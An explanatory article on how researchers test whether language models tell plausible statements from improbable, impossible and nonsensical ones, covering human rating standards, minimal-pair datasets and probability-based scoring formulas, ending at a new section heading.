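# Do Language Models Tell Plausible Statements from Nonsense, and How Can Calibrated Plausibility Be Measured?

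## What it means for a statement to be plausible, impossible or nonsensical

A statement is plausible to the degree that what it describes fits how the world ordinarily works. "The neighbour chilled a drink using ice" describes an ordinary event. With "fire" instead of "ice", the sentence describes something impossible, and with "yesterday", it is hard to say what the sentence describes. Adults easily tell such sentences apart. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn about the world mostly from text. Researchers disagree about how well they distinguish ordinary statements from odd, impossible and meaningless ones, rather than just familiar wording from unfamiliar wording.

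The question matters in practice because people use language models as sources of fact, including in high-stakes settings, as Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is This Just Fantasy?* The models' training text is an uneven guide to the real world because it includes many pages about invented worlds, some nonsense, and more unlikely events than real life does. If a model claimed that a fire cools drinks, it would do little harm, since any reader would catch the error. A wrong treaty date or an invented court case with an ordinary-sounding name is much harder to catch, and a system built to continue text in a likely way tends to make errors of this kind.

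### Four categories

Psychologists have long studied how children and adults tell unlikely events from impossible ones. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) added another category and wrote short event descriptions that differ only in their endings. One of their items has an ending for every category.

| Category | What it covers | "Chilling a drink using ..." |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | Possible and commonplace | ice |
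| Improbable | Possible but unusual | snow |
| Impossible | Against a law of nature, yet imaginable in a world with other laws | fire |
| Inconceivable | A category mistake that nobody can evaluate for any possible world | yesterday |

"Nonsensical" is the everyday word for the last row. The line between impossible and inconceivable is the least familiar of the three, and Hu and colleagues illustrate it with another pair of examples. Levitating a feather with your mind is impossible, but it is easy to imagine, as readers of fantasy novels do. Levitating a feather using the number five is inconceivable, because a number is not the sort of thing that can serve as a tool, even under different laws of physics.

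Nonsensical statements may differ from impossible ones in kind or only in degree. On one view, the mind handles a category error much as a computer program handles a type error, and either stops processing or looks for another meaning. On another view, every event sits on a single scale of probability and the categories are cut-offs along it, such as one in a hundred for the improbable, one in a million for the impossible and one in a trillion for the inconceivable. Hu and colleagues leave the question open. It matters for measurement because, if the difference is one of kind, a single score close to zero may not reveal whether a statement breaks a law of nature or fails to make sense.

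The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. "The number five" might be the label on one hair-dryer in a numbered set, and "washing your hair with applause" becomes ordinary if the sentence continues "playing on a speaker in the bathroom". The researchers code washing one's hair with a rainbow as impossible, but they concede that it could instead break the verb's requirement for a liquid. Labels also differ between papers. Lepori and colleagues class "The laptop bought the teacher" as inconceivable, while others class such sentences as impossible. A neutral term is "animacy violation", which means that a sentence gives a lifeless thing a role that requires a living one.

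### Truth, grammar and frequency

A statement can be true without being plausible, and vice versa. Venus takes longer to rotate once on its axis than to orbit the Sun, which is true but sounds wrong to most people. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false, but it fits what people expect of a capital because Sydney is larger and more famous than Canberra, the actual capital. A good measure of plausibility could well rank the false statement about Sydney above the true one about Venus.

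Some research deliberately equates plausibility with truth. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) counts a statement as plausible if it is factually true, so "Some dogs are canines" qualifies and "Some dogs are cats" does not. This shortcut works for studying whether the content of a conclusion affects how a model judges an argument's logic, but it means that the paper's plausibility scores measure knowledge of facts. In contrast, Eichel and Schulte im Walde (2024) define plausibility without reference to truth in *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement*.

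Grammar is easier to separate from plausibility. The linguist Noam Chomsky's 1957 sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" follows the rules of English syntax but describes nothing anyone could picture. "The moon emerge" uses the wrong verb form, yet most people have seen the event it describes.

Frequency in the world comes closest to plausibility. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, ties plausibility to how likely an event is to occur. But a rare event can still be plausible if it belongs to a more general class of events that can happen. In one of his examples, a dentist breathes helium. Hardly any dentist does this on a given day, but a dentist is a person, helium is a gas, and people can breathe gases in. Eichel and Schulte im Walde similarly treat eating a pebble as less plausible than eating a strawberry, but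 still plausible. Of their examples, only eating a skyscraper is implausible. Frequency helps even less in separating impossible statements from nonsensical ones. Nobody has ever chilled a drink using fire or using yesterday, so both counts are zero.

Frequency in text is a much worse guide to plausibility, and it matters most here because language models learn from text. A written corpus is more likely to mention a person dying than a person breathing, even though people breathe all the time and die only once. Researchers use the term reporting bias for this tendency of writers to leave out what readers can take for granted.

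Readers expect to be told something worth hearing. *Unpredictable But Expected* (Liu, Oh and Demberg, 2026) draws on reading-time experiments in which people first learned that Mary was a surprising person and then read that she was digging a hole with either a fork or a shovel. By the end of the sentence, they tended to read the fork version more easily. If writers meet such expectations, they will often mention unusual events like digging with a fork, and a corpus of their work will underrepresent ordinary ones like digging with a shovel.

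Porada cites a 2003 study by Keller and Lapata, who compared the probabilities of word pairs in a large web corpus with human judgements of their plausibility. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical ordering, was 0.6 for common pairs and close to zero for rare pairs. Most of the difficult cases are rare pairs, because improbable, impossible and inconceivable events all appear rarely in text.

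### Why plausibility comes in degrees

Early theories treated a sentence as either meaningful or anomalous, with no degrees between. In the 1960s Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor proposed that the dictionary entry for a verb lists conditions that its subject and object must satisfy. "Hit" requires a human or a higher animal as its subject, so "Sincerity hit the baseball" counts as anomalous.

Wilks (1975), in *An Intelligent Analyzer and Understander of English*, objected that people constantly say such things as "cars drink gasoline" or "the wind opens doors", and others understand them. Wilks was building a translation program, which would have been useless if it rejected these sentences. Its entry for "drink" therefore lists an animate drinker and a liquid as preferences. The program favours readings that satisfy these preferences but accepts an abnormal reading when the text requires one.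 Wilks added that preferring the normal is quite different from expecting it with some probability.

Later work went the other way on that last point. In 1993 Resnik, in *Selection and Information*, turned preference into a quantity that a computer could estimate by counting. Take all the nouns that serve as objects of verbs and sort them into classes such as foods, people and tools. P(c) is the share of class c among the objects of verbs in general, and P(c | v) is its share among the objects of one verb v. The strength of the verb's preference is then

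strength(v) = Σ P(c | v) × log [ P(c | v) / P(c) ], summed over all classes c.

The sum is large for "eat", because its objects are mostly foods, and near zero for a verb that takes nearly any object. Resnik scored a single pairing by the share of the verb's sum that comes from a class containing the noun. "Eat a meatball" can therefore score well even if the phrase never occurs in the corpus, because a meatball is a food.

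Resnik's model was partly meant to account for the observation that anomaly appears to be "a matter of degree rather than an all-or-nothing phenomenon" (Resnik, 1996, *Selectional constraints*). The same article opens with a five-year-old whose answers seem less gradual. When asked whether a cow could be green, the child thought that cows were usually brown or white, but when asked whether an idea could be green, the child said, "No, silly!" A graded score fits the answer about the cow well, but whether it also explains the answer about the idea depends on the same dispute over kind and degree. Resnik's counts also came from text, so they were subject to reporting bias, a problem that language models have on a far larger scale.

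### How a language model assigns a probability

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training adjusts the model to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in the training text. After "Chilling a drink using", a competent model gives "ice" a much higher probability than "yesterday".

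These predictions also give a probability for a whole sentence. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of a sequence is the chance of its first token, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on:

P(t₁, t₂, ..., tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × ... × P(tₙ | t₁, ..., tₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a very short sentence the probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.02. The sentence's probability is their product, 0.001. Real sentences have far smaller probabilities, so researchers usually work with logarithms, which can be added instead of multiplied. The negative logarithm of a probability is called surprisal, and it is higher for less expected words. In base 2, a token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token with probability 0.02 has a surprisal of about 5.6 bits. Psycholinguists use surprisal because people tend to read high-surprisal words more slowly.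 It can also be measured for part of a sentence. Hu, Sosa and Ullman scored only the ending of each description, given its beginning, so that "ice" and "yesterday" follow the same words.

None of this makes sentence probability a measure of plausibility. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, split the probability of a string s into parts:

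P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), where the sum is over messages m and both values of g, which is 1 if the message is expressed grammatically and 0 if it is not.

Plausibility can affect a sentence's probability through P(m), the chance that somebody expresses the message. Because of reporting bias, this differs from the chance that the event occurs. Wording also affects a sentence's probability. "He went to the store" is more probable than "Cordelia went to the store", though both trips are equally ordinary. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because writers on Earth mostly have one moon in mind. Models can even give impossible events a higher probability than possible ones. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) found that in some conditions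 every model tested, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo, did worse than chance, giving a higher probability to sentences such as one in which a brake gives a car a parking ticket than to one in which an explorer does.

The version of the model that a researcher scores also matters. Developers first produce a base model, which has learned only to predict text. They then train it to follow requests, which turns it into an instruction-tuned model, the type used in chatbots. A base model given a question may answer it or may add more questions, as if continuing a page of exam questions.

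The extra training also shifts the probabilities. Liu and colleagues measured how much a remark such as "Mary is a surprising person" raised the probability a model assigned to an odd word like "fork". The standardised effect was about 1.6 in the base version of Llama-3-8B and about 3.8 in the instruction-tuned version. Some recent models, called reasoning models, also write out intermediate steps before they answer.

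### Ways of getting a judgement out of a model

Researchers can compare the probabilities that a model assigns to two sentences, or they can ask it whether a statement is plausible, as they would ask a person. But a useful answer depends on more than the knowledge being tested. Hu and colleagues give the example of a model that has never seen the word "grammatical". It could understand sentence structure perfectly and still be unable to say which sentences are grammatical.

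Researchers can also record a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing a sentence, and look for patterns that distinguish the categories. Lepori compares this work to neuroscience in Brown University's *Do AI language models 'understand' the real world?* (2026). Another method is to insert nonsense into an ordinary conversation and see whether the model objects or responds as if it made sense.

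These methods can give different results, as the fork and shovel example shows. Liu and colleagues computed surprisal in nine models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families, using contexts that called for something surprising. On average, all nine still assigned more probability to typical words like "shovel" than to odd ones like "fork". When models completed the sentences themselves, the same contexts made their endings more varied and less typical. When the researchers asked reasoning models for explicit judgements, the models preferred the surprising ending, as human readers do, but only if the context directly stated that a surprise was coming.

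## Choosing the statements and the standard to judge them by

A plausibility score means little without a standard to check it against. Take the statement that someone is about to stay awake for five days. People have stayed awake for longer, so it is possible, but very few ever do it. In data that Lepori and colleagues reanalysed, 53% of adults called the statement possible and the rest called it impossible. A score in the middle of a model's range would match these answers well, but it would be far too high as an estimate of how often people stay awake for five days.

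### Four standards

Expert labels are the simplest standard. Researchers write statements for each category and count a model as correct when it scores the more plausible statement in a pair higher. This requires no human ratings, and every pair has a right answer. But researchers can misjudge what other people find plausible. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, collected ratings for pairs in which two people swap roles, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". The average ratings contradicted the labels in about one pair in twenty. The researchers had labeled "The orderly assisted the dentist" as the plausible version, for example, but raters found it slightly more plausible that the dentist assisted the orderly.

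Most work on plausibility relies on human judgments, as Porada notes, and researchers usually average them. The average depends on which question people are asked. Kauf and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how plausible a sentence was, meaning how likely the event it described was to happen in reality. For another set of sentences, they used existing answers to questions such as "How common is it for an actor to win an award?" Few people would find it implausible that an actor won an award, even though most actors never do.

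An average also hides disagreement. A mean of 4 out of 7 can come from a group in which everybody chose 4, or from a group that split between 1 and 7. To keep that information, researchers can compare a model with the whole spread of answers. Eichel and Schulte im Walde go part of the way by treating an event's plausibility as the proportion of judgements that accept it. A common summary of the spread is entropy:

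H = −Σ p × log₂ p, where p is the share of people who chose an answer and the sum is over all the available answers.

With two possible answers, the entropy is 0 bits if everybody agrees and 1 bit if the group splits evenly. Answers about whether someone could stay awake for five days had an entropy of almost exactly 1 bit. Only 5% of the same adults thought someone could stay awake for five years, which gives about 0.29 bits.

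Some of this disagreement is real, since people have different experiences and read sentences differently. The measured disagreement also depends on whose answers the researchers keep. Eichel and Schulte im Walde dropped workers who rejected more than 75% of the events taken from Wikipedia, and workers whose answers rarely matched other people's. These and similar steps reduced 21,317 ratings to 15,571. They removed careless answers, but probably some honest disagreement too. The remaining workers still disagreed more about implausible events than about plausible ones.

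How often things happen in the world is the only standard that does not depend on anyone's opinion, but it is also the hardest to obtain. Reporting bias makes counts from text unreliable, and nobody keeps records of how often people blink, so frequencies are useful mainly for events that somebody counts. For this reason, *Ordinal Common-sense Inference* (Zhang, Duh and colleagues, 2016) used human judgments instead.

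The frequency of an event is also easy to confuse with a system's confidence in a label. Suppose the question is whether a flipped coin will come up heads. Zhang and colleagues argue that a good system should answer "plausible" with complete certainty, although the chance of heads is one half. A researcher who treated that certainty as a forecast of heads would wrongly conclude that the system was badly calibrated.

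### Likelihood and sense are separate questions

In the study that introduced the four categories, Hu and colleagues collected two kinds of human answer that can be compared directly with expert labels. They wrote 70 items like the one about chilling a drink. In the first experiment, 149 native English speakers in the United States saw each opening with one of its endings and chose between "probable", "improbable", "impossible" and "nonsense". They had first read definitions of the categories and completed eight practice trials correctly. In the second experiment, 50 people answered questions such as "How likely is it for someone to bake a cake inside a sigh?" by moving a slider between "extremely unlikely" and "extremely likely". The researchers converted each slider position to a number from 0 to 100.

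| Researchers' label | Answers that matched it | Other answers | Mean likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | 96% | 4% in total | 92.2 |
| Improbable | 55% | 36% probable, 7% impossible | 45.6 |
| Impossible | 63% | 24% nonsense, 12% improbable | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | 83% | 16% impossible | 4.2 |

When people disagreed with the expert labels, they mostly chose a neighbouring category. They disagreed most often about the improbable items, perhaps because what counts as unusual varies between households. One of these items is baking a cake inside an air fryer, which some people do every week. A model that reproduced every expert label would contradict 45% of people's answers about the improbable items, so a perfect score against the labels does not show that a model judges plausibility as people do.

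The two bottom rows matter most for measurement. People usually distinguished the impossible from the nonsensical when they had to name a category, but they rated the two as almost equally likely. Statistical tests found no difference between the ratings (p = 0.37 in a test comparing the whole distributions), so people could not have told the two categories apart by likelihood on this scale alone.

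This shows that an ordinary likelihood rating cannot serve as a test for nonsense. People may still assign different probabilities to the two kinds of event, but a slider from 0 to 100 is too coarse to separate one in a million from one in a trillion. A study that covers all four categories therefore has to ask how likely the event is and, separately, whether the sentence describes anything a person could evaluate.

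Response times also point to a difference between the categories, although they do not explain it. In an earlier conference version of the study, Hu and colleagues found that people took longest to judge whether improbable events were possible, and judged inconceivable events faster than impossible ones. If people stop at a category mistake before estimating any likelihood, they should answer quickly. But a single scale could produce the same pattern, because "yesterday" would lie further than "fire" from the border between possible and impossible, and cases far from a border are easier to decide.

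### Some nonsense is worse than other nonsense

If a category mistake stopped all further thought, all nonsense should seem equally unlikely. Hu, Sosa and Ullman tested this in *Making Sense of Nonsense* (2025) using rankings, which avoid the crowding of ratings at the bottom of a slider. They took 15 inconceivable descriptions from the earlier items, all of which at least 75% of people had called nonsense. They asked 66 people to read the descriptions literally and rank them by how likely they were to happen. "Docking a boat using a lesson" ranked as the most likely, and "growing flowers inside a sneeze" as the least.

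The order was fairly stable across people. When the researchers repeatedly split the participants into random halves and compared the two halves' average rankings, the mean correlation was 0.79. It was 0.91 for 15 impossible events but only 0.16 for sentences made of invented words, such as "gognthing a trylse using a shrorfe", so the agreement did not come from the ranking procedure.

One explanation is that people had a figurative meaning in mind. "Building a house out of language" might suggest a community that shares a way of speaking. Another 36 people therefore rated how good each description was as a metaphor. They also agreed well with one another, but their scores barely correlated with the likelihood rankings (r = 0.05).

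The researchers had more success with the idea that some category mistakes are larger than others. They arranged kinds of things in a small tree, with animate beings and lifeless objects on the concrete branch and numbers and quantities on the abstract one. A shirt that is surprised by a news article is a near miss, because a shirt and a person are both concrete. An inch that applies for a job is a distant mistake, because an inch is abstract. In a preliminary test, 40 people judged the near misses "total nonsense" in 68% of their answers, compared with 84% and 89% for two groups of distant mistakes and 4% for ordinary sentences. Another 56 people ranked a final list of 12 sentences and placed the near misses between the ordinary sentences and the distant mistakes.

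These results do not settle whether nonsense differs from impossibility in kind or in degree. Hu and colleagues suggest that people try to repair nonsensical sentences, much as some programming languages repair a type error by converting one of the inputs. To add the number 2 to the word "armadillo", such a language may treat the 2 as text and return "2armadillo". They also suggest that people find some repairs easier than others. On this account, a category mistake is still a distinct kind of failure, and the degrees come from the effort of repairing it. The evidence is limited to a few dozen sentences and one simple tree.

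A test therefore also needs a graded measure of how much sense a sentence makes. The share of people who call the sentence nonsense, or its average rank among other nonsense sentences, keeps information that a yes-or-no label would lose.

### Building pairs of statements

Comparing two statements is most informative when they differ in only one respect. Researchers call two such statements a minimal pair, and usually make one by swapping roles or replacing a word. Kauf and colleagues used both methods.

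Their largest set, EventsAdapt, adapts materials from a neuroscience study. It turns "The teacher bought the laptop" into "The laptop bought the teacher". The two sentences contain the same words, so neither word frequency nor length can explain a difference in score. A model has to track who did what to whom to score the first higher. In some pairs, the swap puts an inanimate object in the role of a living being. In others, both participants are people, and the swapped version is only unlikely. Another 134 pairs serve as controls and are plausible in either order, such as one about a cheerleader and a quarterback kissing, so a sound measure should give both versions similar scores.

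DTFit, which Vassallo and colleagues published in 2018, changes the last noun instead, so "The actor won the award" becomes "The actor won the battle". This keeps the roles fixed and allows finer contrasts, but the new noun may be rarer, longer or less closely associated with the rest of the sentence. The table gives the average difference between the human ratings of the two versions, scaled so that 1 is the largest possible difference.

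| Set and type of pair | Pairs | Mean difference in ratings | Pairs where ratings matched the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| EventsAdapt, person and object swap roles | 128 | 0.78 | 100% |
| EventsAdapt, two people swap roles | 129 | 0.38 | 95% |
| DTFit, one noun changes | 395 | 0.55 | 99% |

Counting correct pairs treats all of these contrasts as equal, although people see a difference twice as large in the first row as in the second. The perfect agreement in the first row is also partly due to how the raters were selected. Kauf and colleagues kept the answers of 658 out of 966 participants, and one condition for inclusion was rating the ordinary person-and-object sentences at least one point higher than the swapped ones. Anyone who saw no difference between a teacher buying a laptop and a laptop buying a teacher was probably not paying attention, but the filter makes the human result on these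 pairs a poor measure of natural agreement.

Experimenters who change a word often rotate it through all the conditions, so that the same word appears in both a plausible sentence and an implausible one. Hu and colleagues could not do this for the items with four endings, because "yesterday" makes no sense as the tool in any physical action. Instead, they counted how often each ending occurred in a corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens. The inconceivable endings were more common on average than the others. A bias toward frequent wording would therefore tend to make a model favour the nonsensical endings, which would make a correct result less likely.

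### Scales with more than two steps

Comparing two statements shows which is more plausible, but not how plausible either one is. Zhang and colleagues used a five-point scale: very likely, likely, plausible, technically possible and impossible. Workers read a sentence that set the scene and then rated a second statement. For example, if Sam bought a new clock, it is very likely that the clock runs, and if friends decide to go swimming in the ocean, it is impossible that the ocean is carbonated. Zhang and colleagues told workers to judge whether the second statement would be true during the scene or shortly afterwards, because without such a limit, most things are possible in some imaginary world.

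Three workers judged each statement, and the researchers took the middle answer. Workers could also tick a box if a statement did not make sense. The researchers removed the statements marked this way, which were about 25% of the total and mostly generated by a program. The box was meant for incomplete or ungrammatical sentences, so the scale has no separate rating for grammatical sentences that make a category mistake. "A camera is using an object" stayed in the data, and all three workers called it impossible.

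How well people agree on this scale depends on what the statements are about. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024) applied it to answer options from two collections of questions, with five raters for each option. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.64 for general commonsense questions and 0.46 for questions about social situations.

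*STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) combines four levels of plausibility with the strict control of a minimal pair. It used language models to write sets of four sentences that differ only in who performs the action. In one set, someone is catching a soccer ball with their hands on a soccer field. This is clearly plausible for a goalie, somewhat plausible for a referee, somewhat implausible for a hockey player and clearly implausible for a ballerina. Eight psycholinguistics students rated 120 of the sentences and disagreed most about those near the line between plausible and implausible.

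A ballerina can catch a ball, so even the lowest step of this scale describes a possible event. The lowest step on Zhang and colleagues' scale is impossibility, and Hu and colleagues have a category below that. Researchers therefore cannot pool ratings from the three sources as if "implausible" meant the same thing in each.

### One kind of sentence, two labels

The most important disagreement over labels concerns animacy violations such as "The laptop bought the teacher". Kauf and colleagues call most of these sentences impossible, and their paper is subtitled "the gap between the impossible and the unlikely". Michaelov and colleagues also call sentences such as the one about the brake and the parking ticket "impossible". Lepori and colleagues reuse sentences from the same two sources and call them inconceivable.

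The choice of label changes how a result reads. Michaelov and colleagues report in their subtitle that language models' predictions "do not reliably differentiate impossible from improbable events". In Lepori and colleagues' terms, the same result would be that models do not reliably separate nonsense from improbable events. A reader who takes "impossible" to mean breaking a law of nature might conclude that models confuse baking a cake in a freezer with baking one in an air fryer. Michaelov and colleagues did not test sentences of that kind, and they state that animacy violations are only one type of impossibility.

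There are reasons for both labels. Hu and colleagues cite a pair of sentences that show why animacy violations might count as nonsense. A hamster cannot lift a refrigerator because it is too weak, which is a fact about the world, but it cannot entertain one because a refrigerator is not something anyone can entertain, which seems to follow from the meaning of the verb. Hu and colleagues also describe a 2012 experiment by Paczynski and Kuperberg, who recorded electrical activity in the brain while people read about a bass strummed by a drummer or by a drum. Both versions produced the N400, a response that typically follows an unexpected word. Only the version with the drum also produced a later response, the P600. But other experiments have found similar brain activity for violations of world knowledge and violations of word meaning.

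On the other hand, stories are full of talking teapots and jealous toys, and readers easily imagine them. The ratings from *Making Sense of Nonsense* fall in between. The 68% figure comes from a group that mixed animacy violations with mistakes such as dividing 12 by a mile, and it was clearly lower than the figures for more distant mistakes. Neither label fits these sentences well. A test can avoid the problem by reporting results separately for each kind of violation, so that readers can see which kinds a model failed on.

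### Sentences that turn out to make sense

Even researchers who try to collect meaningless sentences often fail. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (Olsen and Padó, 2026) uses 200 "deviant" sentences, 40 drawn at random from each of five datasets. They include events that an adjective supposedly makes impossible ("Dead ice is melted"), animacy violations ("Tina is fired by the radius"), random combinations from Eichel and Schulte im Walde ("The humor requires the merger"), objects with odd relative sizes ("A plane entered a car"), and scrambled metaphors ("The date was a bus").

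Sixteen people rated the sentences from 1 ("nonsensical") to 7 ("makes sense"), with four ratings per sentence. They then read a short context in which the sentence might be used and rated it again. Two small instruction-tuned models, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the contexts. The mean rating rose from 3.87 to 5.33 with Phi's contexts and from 3.85 to 5.38 with Llama's. The rating for "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" rose from 1 to 6 when one context described a fantasy world and another described lightning that made the figures in a portrait seem to run. No context made sense of "Every eggplant wasn't dropping by every mall".

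Both raters gave the top score to 36% of the examples from the adjective dataset, including "An entangled mammal plays", although the dataset places these sentences in its lowest category, "impossible". Ratings of the animacy violations came closest to what one would expect for nonsense, with 1 the most common and 7 the least common.

Olsen and Padó state that raters marked 45.5% of the sentences as purely nonsensical without a context and 24.5% with one, but they don't explain how they counted. These figures can't be the share of ratings at the bottom of the scale, because raters who saw a context gave the lowest score in only 56 of 800 ratings, or 7%. Two looser rules would fit the numbers. The first counts every rating below the neutral midpoint of 4. Without a context, the ratings were spread almost evenly over the seven scores, so a little over three-sevenths of them would qualify. The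 second counts every sentence that received the lowest score at least once. The 56 lowest ratings could easily have fallen on 49 different sentences, which is 24.5% of 200. Under either rule, "purely nonsensical" is too strong a description, and the share of sentences that nobody could interpret is smaller than the reported figures.

The raters alternated between bare sentences and sentences with a context, so they may have started to imagine contexts of their own, as Olsen and Padó acknowledge, and this may have raised the ratings. Making sense in a story also doesn't make a sentence plausible. Of the 400 contexts, 78 relied on fantasy and 55 on a figurative meaning, while 171 described a specific setting that suited the sentence. A magical storm that brings objects to life makes a sentence about a thunderstorm easier to understand, but the event remains impossible. Hu and colleagues told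 their participants to read everything literally, which is probably one reason their inconceivable items looked so much more like nonsense.

Individual raters also agreed poorly. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two people put all the sentences in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated, was only 0.164. Averaging over more people can make up for much of this. If the ratings of any two people correlate at r, and the raters are interchangeable, the reliability of an average over k people follows from the Spearman–Brown formula:

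reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When individuals' ratings correlate at 0.2, the average of two people's ratings has a reliability of 0.33. The reliability rises to 0.71 with ten people and 0.85 with 23, which is roughly the number of ratings Kauf and colleagues collected for each sentence. A model's agreement with human ratings is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many people rated each sentence. If only two people rated a sentence, a model could judge it much as most people would and still appear wrong.

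## Scoring a statement by its probability

The most direct way to test a model against such labels and ratings is to measure the probability it assigns to the statement itself, without asking it a question. The researcher feeds the sentence to the model and records the log probability of each token.

Scoring a statement by its probability requires access to the model's probabilities. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues note in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) that this access is becoming restricted for newer models. Most of the results below therefore come from open models released between 2018 and 2024, and the strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently.

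### Sum, average or ending only

A list of log probabilities still has to become a single score. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) gives three widely used formulas. For a sentence s of n tokens, they are:

sum(s) = log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + ... + log P(tₙ | t₁, ..., tₙ₋₁)

average(s) = sum(s) / n

damped average(s) = sum(s) / ((5 + n) / 6)^0.8

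The sum is the logarithm of the sentence's probability. Each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1, so long sentences score badly even if every word in them is ordinary. The average removes this penalty, and the damped average removes only part of it. For a sentence of 13 tokens, the damped average divides the sum by about 2.4 instead of 13.

Researchers can also score only the ending. By the chain rule,

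log P(sentence) = log P(beginning) + log P(ending | beginning).

The first term is the same for two statements that begin with the same words, so it does not affect their comparison. When the openings differ, leaving the term out prevents a common opening such as "baking a cake" from raising a statement's score.

The table applies the first three formulas to endings of "Chilling a drink using", with invented probabilities. Surprisals are in bits, and lower numbers mean more expected endings. The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, is assumed to split "yesterday" into "yester" and "day".

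| Ending | Probability of each token | Sum | Average | Damped average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ice | 1/4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| snow | 1/256 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| some frozen peas | 1/8, 1/64, 1/4 | 11 | 3.7 | 8.7 |
| fire | 1/1,024 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| yesterday | 1/16,384, 1/2 | 15 | 7.5 | 13.3 |

The sum correctly puts "yesterday" last, but it also ranks "frozen peas" below "fire" because "frozen peas" takes three tokens. The average corrects this but makes a worse error by ranking "yesterday" above both "snow" and "fire". Because "day" is easy to predict after "yester", averaging over the second token halves the score, though the event is no more sensible. The damped average happens to put all five in a reasonable order, but it would fail with other numbers.

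The same problem arises with real models. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) tested whether models prefer "admires" or "admire" after a given subject. For some verbs, the tokeniser stores the plural form as one token and splits the singular into two. They summed the tokens' log-probabilities and analysed these verbs separately. Averaging instead overcorrected and favoured the two-token form. Their test concerned grammar, but the same arithmetic applies to plausibility.

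Splitting an ending into two tokens also lowers the probability a model gives it, regardless of how plausible it is. Tokenisers build their vocabulary from a ranked list of text pieces and stop at an arbitrary size. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) compared pieces just above the cutoff with pieces just below it, which should otherwise be similar. Models gave more probability to text stored as a single token than to text split in two, by a factor of about 2.7 in models with 850 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and up to 17 in small models.

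The choice of formula matters more for some statements than for others. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" contain the same tokens, so dividing both sums by the same number cannot change their order. Scoring only the last word would miss that the second sentence is already odd at "bought". If the statements differ only in their endings, scoring the ending works well, but the researcher has to decide how to handle length. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) averages over the tokens of each ending to find out which reading of an ambiguous Turkish sentence a model scores higher. Researchers can also compute several scores. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) checked its results based on sums against both kinds of average.

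The score also depends on whether the statement ends with a full stop. Without one, the score for "washing your hair with applause" covers every text that begins this way, including those that go on to say the applause comes from a speaker in the bathroom. Hu and colleagues therefore added a full stop to each ending in *Shades of Zero*. The full stop must be scored too, because a left-to-right model predicts "applause" before it processes the full stop.

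### How often the plausible sentence scores higher

Kauf and colleagues used sums to score 1,215 minimal pairs. These included the EventsAdapt and DTFit pairs described earlier, passive versions of the EventsAdapt sentences, and 38 more role swaps, such as a cop arresting a criminal and a criminal arresting a cop. Random guessing would get 50% right.

All five models were base models, ranging from BERT (2018) to a 30-billion-parameter version of MPT (2023). BERT and its relative RoBERTa predict hidden words from the words on both sides, so the chain rule does not apply to them. For these two, the researchers hid each token in turn and added up the log probabilities of the hidden tokens. They also hid any later tokens of the same word, because seeing "day" would make "yester" too easy to predict.

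| | Person and object swap roles | Two people swap roles | One noun changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 100% | 95% | 99% |
| MPT | 97% | 84% | 93% |
| RoBERTa | 98% | 78% | 91% |
| BERT | 95% | 77% | 86% |
| GPT-J | 93% | 75% | 89% |
| GPT-2 | 95% | 74% | 88% |

In the first column, where the implausible sentences are mostly animacy violations, the models came close to human accuracy. They did much worse on pairs where the implausible event was, for example, a boy tutoring a nanny. Human accuracy also fell on these pairs, but by only 5 percentage points, compared with 13 to 22 for the models.

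The sentences in the third column all describe a person acting on an object, as in the first column, but the implausible versions are merely unlikely. The models were less accurate here than in the first column, so the presence of two people cannot fully explain the gap. Kauf and colleagues suggest that reporting bias is partly responsible, since it affects unlikely events, whereas laptops that buy teachers hardly appear in text at all.

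Among seven left-to-right models, even the smallest handled the animacy violations well, and accuracy on the pairs with two people rose steadily with size. MPT, the largest of the seven, still did worse than humans, but much larger models may have matched human accuracy since then.

Most models failed on 19 of the 391 active EventsAdapt pairs. The errors on four of these pairs were reasonable, because the human ratings also contradicted the researchers' label. Other errors were less reasonable. For example, only one of the five models scored "The craftsman taught the trainee" above "The trainee taught the craftsman", although people rated the first as clearly more plausible.

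### Why the score of a single sentence means little

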